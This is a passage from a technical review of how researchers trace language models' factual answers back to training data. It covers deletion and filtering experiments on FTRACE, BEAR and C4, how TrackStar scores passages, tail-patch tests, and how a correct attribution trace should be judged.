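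In seed-by-seed comparisons, replacing the loss added 32 points for TRAK, 15 for EK-FAC and 16 for Grad-Dot, the three gradient-based methods. Keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens, which had been essential in the CATT runs with distractors, changed the result by a few points at most. A training example in FTRACE-TREx is a single sentence with a short answer, so there may be less irrelevant text to discard.

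### Why most of the answers survived

In the toy model, deleting 90% of a fact's sources has little effect because the rest can replace them. Yu and colleagues, however, deleted all of the annotated proponents, so whatever preserved the answers must have been outside the labelled set.

The explanation could be other sentences that state the same facts but have no label. Akyürek and colleagues warn that the annotations are partly automatic and may contain errors. Park and colleagues include such errors among their possible explanations, though they doubt that errors alone could account for so large a difference. The errors that matter here are missing labels, and a few may be enough, because a single remaining statement keeps half the weight in the toy model. The wrong labels described above don't matter here, because deleting a sentence that doesn't state the fact should not harm the model's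 answer.

BM25's result is some evidence against this explanation. A sentence that restates a fact usually names both entities, so BM25 should rank it highly whether or not it has a label. Yet deleting the sentences BM25 retrieved caused a drop of only 15 points. That deletion also left about a quarter of the annotated proponents in the data, however, which may have been enough to preserve the facts. A clearer test would delete both the annotated proponents and the sentences BM25 retrieved.

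Missing labels could explain why deleting the annotated proponents has so little effect, but they don't explain the large effect of deleting EK-FAC's choices. Those deletions left 72% of the proponents in place, along with any restatements that EK-FAC had missed, so the model still had plenty of sentences that state the fact. It nevertheless lost about half of the answers that the controls gave, which is hard to explain if the model mainly needed such sentences.

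Pretraining may also explain the small effect of removing the proponents. The model had been trained on Wikipedia before fine-tuning, and every retraining started from that same pretrained model, so the original copies of the deleted sentences had already influenced it. Akyürek and colleagues raised this problem for retrieval scores. Neither of the later papers uses it to explain the removal results, so applying it here is an inference, but their method of selecting facts makes it quite plausible. The later papers counted a fact as new if the pretrained model's first answer was wrong. Akyürek and colleagues had required the right answer to be missing from the first three, so a fact whose right answer came second or third would fail their test but could pass the later one.

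Two fairly simple checks could test this. One is to measure how much probability the pretrained model already gave each of the 50 answers, and see whether the answers it nearly got right are the ones that survive deletion. The other is to run the removal test on FTRACE-Synth, where the pretrained model answered nothing correctly and the fine-tuned model answered 81% correctly. If deleting all the sources of a synthetic fact removes the answer, then the real facts survive because of something that synthetic facts lack, such as pretraining copies, unlabelled restatements or other indirect evidence. Both published removal tests used only the real half of the benchmark.

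Yu and colleagues suggest that EK-FAC has a large effect because its highest-ranked examples include many that teach the model what kind of answer a relation calls for. Park and colleagues had proposed something similar, giving the example that a model might learn to call a person from Korea "Korean" from a sentence saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining (2026)* similarly says that the examples found in earlier fact-tracing work make an answer more likely by teaching the model about the relation or the entity, without stating the fact.

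To test this, Yu and colleagues looked at the other facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning. Of these, 5,797 shared a relation with one of the 50 facts and 2,590 did not. Deleting the annotated proponents lowered accuracy on the same-relation facts by 1.1 points, while deleting the examples EK-FAC selected lowered it by 13.9 points. Accuracy on facts with other relations changed by at most 4 points after any of the deletions. EK-FAC had thus found examples that the model used for a whole relation, rather than examples it needed for facts in general.

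This collateral damage accounts for only part of the effect. If the examples EK-FAC chose had taught the model only the general pattern of each relation, removing them should have hurt the 50 facts about as much as the other facts with the same relations. But the 50 facts lost 46 points and the others lost 13.9, so about 32 points of the loss came from something more specific. The same subtraction leaves about 8 points for the annotated proponents and 13 for BM25. The comparison is rough, partly because the 50 facts were limited to ones the model got right halfway through training, and the others were not. That should have made the 50 more stable, so the real difference may be larger.

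Partial knowledge from pretraining and the need for a pattern may also both contribute. Suppose the pretrained model has weakly learned where someone was born but doesn't reliably fill in the blank with a city. Fine-tuning on other people's birthplaces could teach it to answer with a city, and the right one would then rank first. Deleting the sentences about that person would change little, but deleting those about other people's birthplaces would make the model lose the answer. This is again an inference, and it doesn't explain why the 50 facts lost so much more than others with the same relation.

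Part of the remaining 32 points could come from examples that share the answer. Akyürek and colleagues included a hundred of these in each list of candidates because they noticed that attribution methods tend to retrieve them. An example about another pianist could raise the probability of "piano" for Leighton without helping on a question whose answer is "violin", even though both questions involve the same relation. The collateral figure averages over all answers, so it would largely miss this effect. One could estimate the effect's size by comparing the existing retrained models' accuracy on same-relation facts that share an answer with one of the 50 and on those that don't. There should be enough of both, since the benchmark's 31,479 questions involve only 2,266 different objects, which are usually the answers.

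## Filtering natural facts out of a pretraining corpus

In the FTRACE removal tests, every retraining started from a model that had already trained on Wikipedia, so the model may have already learned the answers from earlier copies of the deleted sentences. Experimenters can avoid this by deleting statements of a fact from the corpus before pretraining a new model from random parameters. If the new model still gives the right answer, either the deletion missed some statements of the fact or the model could answer without any.

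### Deleting whole documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, first showed that accuracy on trivia questions correlated with the number of relevant pretraining documents. For each question, they used a program that recognizes named entities to count the documents in several pretraining corpora that mention both the question's main entity and the answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. As the count rose from about 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to more than 55%.

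Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since on a similar set of questions, people who could see the relevant text did best where there were the fewest matching documents. To test directly whether the number of matching documents affects a model's accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4. They drew 100 questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every matching document and trained a second model on what was left.

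The second model did significantly worse on questions that originally had many matching documents. Both models did poorly on questions that had few, so accuracy had little room to fall. Deleting all of a fact's sources produces the same pattern in the toy model.

However, the deletion removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at the questions whose documents they had removed, but a generally weaker model would do worse on those questions too. A model trained on a random 70% of C4 would have been a better comparison. Most of the deleted documents also probably didn't state the answer. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 matching documents and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained some relevant information, so the deletion also removed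 a lot of indirect evidence.

### Deleting sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues used a much narrower filter. They trained GPT-2 medium, which has about 356 million parameters, from scratch twice, once on 4.8 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and once on a 5.6-billion-token English sample of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Patent claims make up the largest part of the Common Corpus sample. They trained each model for one pass over its data.

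The 7,731 facts came from the BEAR benchmark. For each fact, the model ranks 5 to 60 candidate answers by the probability it gives to the whole sentence with each answer filled in, such as "X was born in Y". A fact counts as learned only if the right answer ranks first in all three wordings of the fact, which random guessing would achieve for 0.04% of the facts.

Sindlinger and colleagues focused on supported facts, those whose two entities appear together in at least ten sentences of the corpus. Wikipedia contained 3,221 of these and Common Corpus contained 601. The models had learned 20.5% of those in Wikipedia and 18.8% of those in Common Corpus.

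For each supported fact that a model had learned, they deleted every sentence that mentions both entities. They also deleted sentences that mention only one of them, if that entity has fewer than 30,000 mentions in the corpus. Without this limit, they would have had to delete every sentence that mentions Europe, for instance, which would have changed the corpus as a whole. The filter removed 2.3 million sentences from Wikipedia, or 1.2% of the total. This is about 3,600 sentences per targeted fact, most of which presumably mention only one of the two entities.

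When new models were trained on the filtered text, accuracy on the supported facts fell by only 3.2 percentage points on Wikipedia and 3.7 on Common Corpus. The same procedure had a far larger effect on grammar. Deleting sentences containing reflexives such as "himself" from Common Corpus reduced accuracy at choosing the right reflexive from 75.0% to 49.9%, which is chance level.

The small drops for facts are misleading because only 659 of the 3,221 supported facts could be lost. The full Wikipedia model already answered the other 2,562 incorrectly, and the filter did not target them. The table separates the two groups and adds a smaller model that Sindlinger and colleagues trained on 1.3 billion tokens of Common Corpus.

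| Corpus | Supported facts | Learned by the full model | Lost after filtering | Kept | Gained | Net change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 4.8 billion tokens | 3,221 | 659 | 261 (40%) | 398 | 158 | −3.2 |
| Common Corpus, 5.6 billion | 601 | 113 | 52 (46%) | 61 | 30 | −3.7 |
| Common Corpus, 1.3 billion | 309 | 73 | 40 (55%) | 33 | 12 | −9.1 |

The filtered Wikipedia model lost 40% of the facts whose sentences were missing from its training data. It also got 158 facts right that the full model got wrong, which hid much of the loss.

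Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to competition between answers. If the filter removes "Warsaw", it no longer competes with "Prague" as the answer to a question about the capital of the Czech Republic, and "Prague" can come first. One could check this by looking at the wrong answers that the full model preferred on the 158 questions. If the explanation is right, many of them should be names that the filter removed or made rarer.

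The gains could also be noise. The two models started from the same parameters but trained on their data in different orders, and there was only one pair of models for each corpus. If two equally good models differ only by chance, each should be right where the other is wrong about equally often. Noise that produced all 158 gains would therefore also produce about 158 losses, leaving about 103 losses, or 16% of the targeted facts, due to the filter. If there was no noise, all 261 losses, or 40%, would be due to the filter. The filter's real effect is therefore probably between 16% and 40%. If the facts are independent, a split of 261 to 158 is about five standard deviations from even, so it is unlikely that the filter did nothing, although one training run can also turn out worse overall than another.

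The results also depend heavily on the scoring method. Sindlinger and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in a sentence, which favors short names because every additional token lowers the total. When they divided the total by length instead, accuracy on the supported Wikipedia facts was 7.9% before filtering and 7.1% after. On Common Corpus, it rose from 7.4% to 8.9%. Dividing by length is also biased, because the result depends on how the tokenizer splits each name. Still, the difference suggests that many facts counted as "learned" partly because of the length of the answer.

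### What influence functions retrieved

Sindlinger and colleagues then checked whether influence functions rank the deleted sentences highly. They tested TrackStar, K-FAC (a simpler version of EK-FAC) and GradSim, which compares gradients without correcting for curvature. For each fact, the methods ranked a fixed sample of five million sentences plus all the sentences that the filter had removed for that fact. To isolate the fact, they scored each sentence $d$ by the difference between its influence on the true statement $q^+$ and its influence on a false one $q^-$:

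$$\Delta I(d)=I(d,q^+)-I(d,q^-)$$

For example, $q^+$ could be "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" and $q^-$ the same sentence with "Prague".

At best, 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences from Wikipedia and 35% of those from Common Corpus mentioned both entities. TrackStar was the most accurate method on facts, with K-FAC close behind. These figures are far above chance, because ten random sentences would almost never include one that mentioned both entities. But a perfect score was possible, since every fact had at least ten such sentences.

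This comparison puts BM25 at a disadvantage because the true and false statements differ only in the answer. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the words they share and leaves a ranking by the answer's name. BM25 did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the true statement alone.

The influence functions mostly retrieved text about one of the entities. In K-FAC's top ten on Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences mentioned only one entity, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. A smaller number stated the same relation with a different answer, or used the relation's wording, such as "capital of", without either entity.

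About 22% of the sentences had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these named an entity from the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues blame the scaling of every gradient to length one. A name supplies most of the gradient in such a short sentence, and after scaling, the sentence counts as much as a long one that states the fact. Dilution in CATT was the opposite problem, because the rest of a long document outweighed the few tokens that mattered.

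The methods may be more accurate than their low precision suggests. The filter had also removed single mentions of all but the most common entities, and no model was trained on a corpus with only the joint mentions removed. The single mentions may therefore have caused some of the losses, in which case a method that ranked them highly was right, even though they count as errors in the score.

The choice of facts also affects the result. Sindlinger and colleagues tested attribution only on facts that the full model had learned and the filtered model had not. This is sensible, because only these facts give evidence that the deleted sentences mattered. But it leaves out the 398 Wikipedia facts that the filtered model still learned, which probably include those that are easiest to guess and those with the most undetected restatements. Precision on natural facts in general could therefore be lower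 than the measured precision. Noise pushes the measured precision down, because the filtered model may have lost some facts by chance, and the deleted sentences may have had nothing to do with those.

The sample probably also made the task easier. It held only about one in 39 of Wikipedia's sentences but all the sentences that the filter removed for the fact. A search of the full corpus would have to distinguish those removed sentences from many more mentions of the same common names.

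### Replacing documents partway through training

Because pretraining a new model for every test is expensive, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) reran only short stretches of pretraining in *Rewriting History*. They looked for facts that OLMo 2, an open model, first got right at a particular checkpoint and still got right later. In the training data just before that checkpoint, they replaced the relevant documents with unrelated ones. They then resumed training from the previous checkpoint and tested the model on the facts again. Each stretch lasted 500 steps for the one-billion-parameter model and 150 for the seven-billion-parameter model.

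Their first set of facts came from ParaRel, which also links pairs of entities. Replacing every document that mentions both entities changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. This lowered accuracy, but accuracy was still 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always gives the relation's most common answer. Replacing every document that mentions either entity completely suppressed learning of the facts, but changed 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the result.

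Nadkarni and colleagues also tried replacing the documents with ones that express the same relation between other entities. This had a similar effect to using unrelated documents. At this stage of training, the model seems to have needed text about the particular pair, not just more examples of the relation. In FTRACE, by contrast, deleting examples that seemed to teach a relation did considerable harm.

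Exam questions often can't be reduced to two entities, so for each question they replaced the 1,000 documents that a search method ranked highest. They compared BM25 with DPR, which uses trained numerical representations to match questions to documents by meaning. MMLU covers 57 subjects, while OpenBookQA and SciQ contain science questions. The table gives accuracy on the selected questions, averaged over three runs. Always choosing the most common answer option would give 25% to 28%.

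| Questions and model | Number of questions | Original documents | BM25's choices replaced | DPR's choices replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1 billion parameters | 160 | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| MMLU, 7 billion | 77 | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 |
| OpenBookQA, 1 billion | 47 | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 |
| OpenBookQA, 7 billion | 50 | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
| SciQ, 1 billion | 424 | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 |
| SciQ, 7 billion | 353 | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 |

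Replacing the documents BM25 retrieved lowered accuracy by 13 to 42 points, and replacing those DPR retrieved lowered it by 4 to 30. In exploratory runs, replacing 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 made very little difference. This could be because the first 1,000 already included nearly all the useful documents, or because neither method could find the others.

BM25's advantage may come partly from removing more text. For SciQ and the smaller model, the documents it chose made up 18.9% of the tokens, compared with 10.3% for DPR, whose lists for different questions probably overlapped more. Nadkarni and colleagues also used GPT-5 to judge whether the documents stated the answer, and BM25 found more that did. The share of such documents ranged from 10% to 61% across datasets and search methods, so many of the replaced documents were at most indirect evidence.

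They also ran the experiment in reverse by moving relevant documents earlier in training. Using documents selected with BM25, they raised the larger model's accuracy on SciQ questions it would normally have learned later from 11.9% to 59.4%. The documents clearly help the model learn, but moving them didn't make it learn all the facts early.

The column for the original documents provides a baseline for judging the other removal tests. Its models repeated the same stretch of training with the same data in the same order, yet failed on 10% to 22% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute this to small numerical differences in training across several processors. If the Wikipedia model of Sindlinger and colleagues were equally unstable, retraining it without any filter would lose roughly 70 to 145 of its 659 facts. The number could be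 higher, since their two models also trained on the data in different orders.

The short stretches also have drawbacks. Every selected fact was one the model had just begun to answer correctly, and such facts are probably easier to disrupt than those it had known for longer. Earlier batches also stayed unchanged, so documents in them may have helped the model keep giving some correct answers. FTRACE has a similar weakness, but the earlier exposure here was a few thousand steps at most rather than a complete pretraining.

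### Missed statements or answers without statements

A targeted fact may survive sentence filtering because the filter misses some of the sentences that state it. Sindlinger and colleagues matched entities by their labels, aliases and related country names, and acknowledge that this may not cover every form. Biographies are an obvious problem because they usually switch to a surname or a pronoun after the first sentence. If "Curie" alone is not on the list of aliases, the filter would treat "Curie was born in Warsaw" as a mention of Warsaw only, and would keep it if Warsaw has at least 30,000 mentions. "She was born in Warsaw" could also survive, but a model could learn the fact from it only if a sentence that names her had survived nearby.

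In the toy model, a few leftover statements preserve most of the weight. If each fact has a few hundred statements and the filter catches 97% of them, the remaining 3% may be enough for the model to learn the fact.

The large effect that Kandpal and colleagues found is consistent with this explanation. Deleting every document that names both entities also removes the sentences in those documents that use a surname or a pronoun. But their filter removed 30% of the corpus, and their model had to write an answer instead of ranking a list, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

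The other possibility is that the model can reach the answer without any statement of the fact. The simplest way is through an answer prior, a preference for certain answers regardless of the subject, such as "English" for any question about a language. With such a prior, the model can be right about people who never appeared in its training data. A subject's name can also reveal the answer. ParaRel includes the facts that Mezhdurechensky District is in Russia and that the Ferrari 365 is a product of Ferrari. A baseline that always gives the most common answer doesn't account for such clues, so it probably understates how well a model can guess. Sindlinger and colleagues dropped 13 relations from each corpus because one entity's name contained the other's or the two shared a form, but a name can suggest a country or a language without containing it.

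According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues found in *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) that models recalled some facts whose two entities never appeared together in any matched text, and attributed this to answer priors and to transfer from related facts.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how common such answers are. The Wikipedia model got 13.4% of all 7,731 BEAR facts right, or about 1,036. Of these, 659 were supported facts, so it must have got about 377 of the other 4,510 right, or 8.4%. Those 4,510 facts each had fewer than ten matching sentences, and 1,875 had none. Filtering kept 12.4% of the supported facts. So if supported facts are no easier to guess than unsupported ones, guessing and learning from a handful of sentences could together explain about two-thirds of the facts kept on Wikipedia.

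On Common Corpus the same calculation gives 2.3% and 10.1%, so this explanation would account for only about a quarter of the survivors. The supported facts there concern better-known entities, which may be easier to guess but also have more restatements for the filter to miss. The calculation can't fully separate the two explanations, because the filter and the count of matching sentences use the same name matching and so miss the same statements.

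Kandpal and colleagues found some evidence against a simple answer prior. Among questions with fewer than five matching documents, accuracy no longer correlated with the number of documents that mention the answer. If models often gave a name because it was frequent, they should have been more accurate on questions with common answers. Priors may matter less in these trivia questions because the model has to produce the name, whereas in BEAR it only has to rank the right name above a few dozen others.

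Removing all mentions of an entity has a stronger effect than removing only joint mentions, but the reason is unclear. Nadkarni and colleagues searched for exact strings, so a document that names the subject but calls the answer by an alias counts as a single mention. Replacing all single mentions therefore removes both restatements that the joint search missed and text that teaches the model about one entity. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), by Cohen, Carré and colleagues, has the same ambiguity, because anonymizing a name hides every statement about the entity and every other mention of it at once. Sindlinger and colleagues cite that paper and *Rewriting History* as evidence that removing or anonymizing entity names suppresses fact learning.

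Both explanations are probably right for some facts, but we can't tell from the small net drop in accuracy how many facts each one explains. Synthetic data avoid much of the problem. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained models on invented biographies in which the models could predict certain words only if they had learned the facts about the person. With natural facts, experimenters have to measure guessing separately. They could ask the filtered model the same questions about invented people with similar names. If it ranks Warsaw first for them too, it didn't need a statement about Curie. They could also search the filtered corpus for surnames near the surviving answers, delete any statements they find and train again. Training a second model on the full corpus in a new order would show how many of the 261 losses happen without any filtering.

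## Tracing natural facts across a whole pretraining corpus

Experimenters have to search a web-sized corpus for a natural fact's sources before they can delete them. Chang and colleagues designed TrackStar to search all of C4, which has 365 million passages and about 160 billion tokens. Earlier gradient-based studies of models with billions of parameters had each traced fewer than 100 answers and searched only a sample of the training text.

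### How TrackStar scores a passage

TrackStar turns the gradient of any text $z$, whether a passage or a question with its answer, into a list of 65,536 numbers:

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

The calculation runs from right to left. It first divides each entry of the gradient by $\sqrt{V}$, the typical size of that entry during training. Without this step, a few parameters with unusually large gradients could dominate every score. Adafactor, the optimizer that trained the model, already keeps a running estimate of $V$.

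$P$ is a random projection that compresses the result. The compressed gradients for C4 still take 87 terabytes, but TrackStar computes them once and can reuse them for any later question.

$R$ approximates the Hessian, using products of the compressed gradients' own entries. The passage and the question each get a factor of $R^{-1/2}$, so multiplying them together gives $R^{-1}$, which stands in for the inverse Hessian of the influence formula. With an ordinary $R$, many of the highest-ranked passages merely resembled the question's template. Chang and colleagues therefore mixed two versions, one computed from the test questions and one from the training text:

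$$R=\lambda R_{\text{eval}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}}$$

For C4 they set $\lambda$ to 0.99, which reduces the weight of roughly the 1,000 strongest directions that the test questions have in common.

Finally, TrackStar scales both lists to length one and takes their dot product, so the score is a cosine between −1 and 1. Scaling keeps long passages from dominating the ranking, but it also discards information about the size of the effect. In the one-parameter toy model, every statement of a fact would score 1, whether the fact has one source or 1,000. TrackStar's scores can rank passages for a question, but they don't estimate how much worse the model would do without a passage.

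### 5,415 facts and their labels

Chang and colleagues trained models with 154 million, one billion and eight billion parameters. They took 1.2 million facts from T-REx, which also supplied the real half of FTRACE, and wrote a prompt for each of 97 relations, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". The largest model completed 32.4% of the prompts correctly.

The attribution tests used 5,415 facts, balanced by how many C4 passages mention both entities, with 1,000 facts in each of five ranges from 1–10 passages to 10,000–100,000, and 415 facts with more than 100,000. The sample also included only a limited number of facts that all three models got wrong. As a result, the largest model answered about 71% of the sample correctly, so saturation probably affects this sample more than it would a random one.

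One test covered 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, in which T-REx labels an average of 2.5 sentences per fact. C4 has no labels, so for the other test Chang and colleagues used T5 11B, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one text entails another. They used it to score each retrieved passage three sentences at a time, and counted the passage as stating the fact if any three-sentence window scored at least 0.5. When they checked 100 accepted and 100 rejected passages by hand, they found error rates of 13% and 11%. About half of the errors were borderline cases in which a passage strongly implied the fact.

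### Adding a passage instead of deleting it

Chang and colleagues measure influence with a tail-patch test, which avoids pretraining an eight-billion-parameter model again for every deletion. They train the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and record the change in the probability of the right answer. They then restore the model and repeat this for the other passages, averaging the changes over the first ten for each fact.

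Testing one method takes about 54,000 such steps. The original pretraining took 187,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each, so the test processes about 1/3,500 as many sequences as retraining the model once would.

The test still depends on what the model already knows. Suppose one number $s$ controls the answer's probability through $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$. With learning rate $\eta$, one step on a statement of the answer raises $s$ by $\eta(1-p)$, and the probability rises by approximately

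$$\Delta p\approx \eta\,p\,(1-p)^2$$

This is $0.125\,\eta$ at $p=0.5$ but only $0.0001\,\eta$ at $p=0.99$. One factor of $1-p$ comes from the saturated gradient, and the other arises because a probability near 1 has little room to rise. The results show a milder version of this pattern. TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability by 1.42 percentage points for facts the model got wrong and by 0.69 for facts it got right. For the labelled Wikipedia sentences, the rises were 1.10 and 0.32.

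Redundancy weakens an addition test less than a deletion test. In the toy model, a gradient step on one more statement moves the weight by $2\eta/(n+1)$. This step is about 500 times smaller with 1,000 existing sources than with one, whereas the leave-one-out effect is about 500,000 times smaller. Retraining on the remaining sources offsets most of the effect of deleting a document, but no retraining follows the single extra step.

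The tail-patch test measures what the model would learn from a passage now, which may differ from what it learned from that passage during pretraining. The test also favors gradient-based methods. For a small step of plain gradient descent on the passage, the rise in the answer's log-probability is approximately proportional to the dot product of the passage's gradient and the answer's gradient, and TrackStar ranks passages by a corrected version of that product. A good tail-patch score confirms that TrackStar's compression and corrections have kept the relevant information. It is weaker evidence that the model would have answered differently without the passage.

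The test also doesn't check how specific the effect is. A page about Addis Ababa may raise the probability of "Addis Ababa" for any question about where an Ethiopian died. Measuring the rise again with another person's name in the prompt, and subtracting it from the original rise, would separate support for the fact from support for the answer in general.

### BM25 finds statements and TrackStar finds influence

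The table gives results for the largest model. "Found" is the share of facts stated in at least one of the first ten passages. Gecko is a general text-embedding model. The row below TRAK is TrackStar without $R$.

| Method | Wikipedia: mean reciprocal rank | Wikipedia: found | Wikipedia: tail-patch, points | C4: mean reciprocal rank | C4: found | C4: tail-patch, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
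| Labelled sentences | – | – | 0.52 | – | – | – |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 77.3% | 0.41 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 79.4% | 0.31 | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.1% | −0.02 | – | – | – |
| TrackStar without $R$ | 0.300 | 41.3% | 0.71 | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6% | 0.90 | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

BM25 found a statement of the fact in C4 far more often than TrackStar, but TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability two and a half times as much. Even the labelled Wikipedia sentences had less effect than the sentences TrackStar chose. The pattern held when Chang and colleagues reworded the prompts in two other ways. In the FTRACE removal tests, too, deleting the labelled sources did less damage than deleting examples chosen by the better gradient-based methods.

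The C4 results are more relevant to attribution than the Wikipedia results because the models trained only on C4. A Wikipedia sentence that isn't in C4 can't have caused any of their answers. The Wikipedia test shows whether a method finds text that would help the model, including text the model never trained on.

Scaling gradients to length one made the largest difference. Without scaling or $R$, the method found a statement in C4 for only 1.5% of facts, often because it ranked long, irrelevant passages first. TrackStar did much worse on the invented facts in CATT, and in the filtering study most of the sentences it retrieved did not mention both entities. Its results on C4 may therefore not carry over to other models and corpora.

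TRAK did much worse when it had more candidates to search. Chang and colleagues measured a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 for TRAK with about 300 distractors per fact, as in the original FTRACE test, but only 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences.

They attribute much of this to the log-odds gradients that TRAK uses. When they multiplied each token's gradient by $1-p$, which restores the ordinary cross-entropy gradient, the mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.001 to 0.122. Yu and colleagues found the opposite on CATT, where removing this factor greatly improved most methods.

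The difference may come from which tokens the model predicts confidently. In CATT, these included the tokens that state the fact. In ordinary text that a model hasn't memorized, many are probably punctuation, function words and the ends of long names, and log-odds would give these more weight. Neither paper tests this explanation, but it suggests that the log-odds repair should be tested on a pretraining corpus before anyone relies on it there.

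TrackStar's mean reciprocal rank rose with model size and the number of training tokens. Chang and colleagues conclude that more capable models rely more on passages that actually state a fact. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the gap between influence and factual support as narrowing with scale.

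But the rank could also rise because entities are easier to tell apart in a better model's gradients, without any change in what the model relies on. Grosse and colleagues found that larger models are influenced by text more abstractly related to their output, which seems to be the opposite trend. The gap remained wide even in the largest model.

### What the influential passages say

Chang and colleagues classified the top ten C4 passages that TrackStar retrieved for each fact by how they related to the fact. For facts whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the retrieved passages stated the fact, and about another 40% matched at least part of one entity's name. Across all facts, 62% of the retrieved passages contained at least part of the answer.

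The passages that don't state the fact can still support the answer. For the question of whom Disneyland is named after, the first passage says that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw, and a model can learn the relation's pattern from it. For the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the first passage gives his birthplace as Amsterdam, from which a model could guess Dutch. Some results are noise, such as the first passage for the city where Cadillac was founded, which advertises a podcast about comics and video games.

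Rare facts had more partial matches. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. The first two passages TrackStar returned are about a professor and a singer who are also named Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name, in which case these passages reasonably explain its answer even though neither mentions Shumye's death.

For facts with at least 10,000 matching passages, the share of retrieved passages that state the fact fell again, even though there were many more such statements to find. Chang and colleagues suggest saturation as one cause, because a model learns common facts early. They also blame faulty entries in T-REx, such as a question about which country "City" is in. As in FTRACE, facts with more sources are also more saturated, so the drop can't be attributed to redundancy alone.

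"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" doesn't report retrieval or tail-patch scores by how often a fact appears in the corpus, so it is unclear whether TrackStar's advantage over BM25 in the tail-patch test is the same for a fact with five sources as for one with 50,000.

They also searched for the sources of wrong answers. For 28.5% of the 1,592 facts that the largest model got wrong, at least one of the first ten passages stated the model's answer. Many of these answers were acceptable alternatives, such as "actor" instead of "comedian" for Ricky Gervais. For the rest, most of the passages matched the answer or the question only partly, which suggests the model was guessing.

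### The answer in the top 500 documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to search for the sources of answers from larger models, two of Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. EK-FAC worked with much larger gradients than TrackStar's compressed ones, and the researchers could make only one pass over the documents. This limited them to about 80 questions per model, 40 of them factual, and to a sample of five million documents containing 2.5 billion tokens.

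For each question, Ruis and colleagues looked for the answer in the 500 highest-ranked documents, first with a larger language model and then by hand. They found it at least once for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. They expect a lower figure for the larger model because its questions were more obscure, such as when the Beinecke Library opened. Sindlinger and colleagues later cited the result as "30–55%", but the two figures come from largely different questions, with only 16 of the 40 in common.

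The answer appeared 30 times among the 20,000 top-ranked places for the smaller model, and 15 times for the larger model. Such low counts don't necessarily mean that EK-FAC missed the sources, since many may not have been in the sample. If the full corpus had a trillion tokens, for example, the sample would contain one document in 400. A fact stated in 100 documents would then have a 22% chance of appearing in the sample, compared with 92% for a fact stated in 1,000. To judge the 55%, we would need to know how many of the questions had an answer in the sample.

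The choice of questions also matters. Ruis and colleagues deliberately included equal numbers of questions that each model answered correctly and incorrectly, and there is no reason to expect the documents that influenced a wrong answer to contain the right one.

Many of the documents with the answer were in languages other than English, including Spanish and Portuguese. A search for English names could miss them, so it may undercount a fact's sources. For example, a filter that looks for "Warsaw" would leave "Marie Curie nació en Varsovia" in the corpus.

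Ruis and colleagues found that, for the larger model, influence was slightly less concentrated for factual questions than for mathematical reasoning. They had expected factual answers to depend on a few documents and reasoning to depend on many. They suggest that a model may have to see the same information repeatedly to memorize it, which would spread influence over many documents. They caution that noise could explain the difference, but their suggestion fits the evidence from planted facts that a single exposure is usually not enough.

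### What a correct trace should contain

Suppose 1,000 passages state a fact, and four of the first ten passages TrackStar retrieves are among them. By the retrieval measure of Chang and colleagues, this is a complete success. Under Recall@N, which Yu and colleagues use, the correct trace is all 1,000 passages, so the four make up only 0.4% of it. The tail-patch test might give most of the credit to the six passages that don't state the fact. And if we deleted all ten and retrained, the model would probably still give the same answer. The results differ because the measures rest on different assumptions about what a trace is for.

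Someone checking an answer needs only one passage that states it, and any of the 1,000 will do. This is the best reason to accept any such passage as a correct trace. Requiring a particular source would penalize a method for finding another that is just as good.

*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured how much retrieval scores drop when pages with the same evidence as the reference pages are counted as wrong, using searches of long visual documents such as financial reports. On 154 questions, BM25's first result was correct 41.6% of the time when only the verified reference pages counted, and 44.8% when other pages with the same evidence counted too. The difference is small, but facts in a web corpus have far more alternative sources than facts in a single report. The drawback of counting alternative sources is that they may not have influenced the model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*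 calls this kind of support corroborative, as opposed to contributive.

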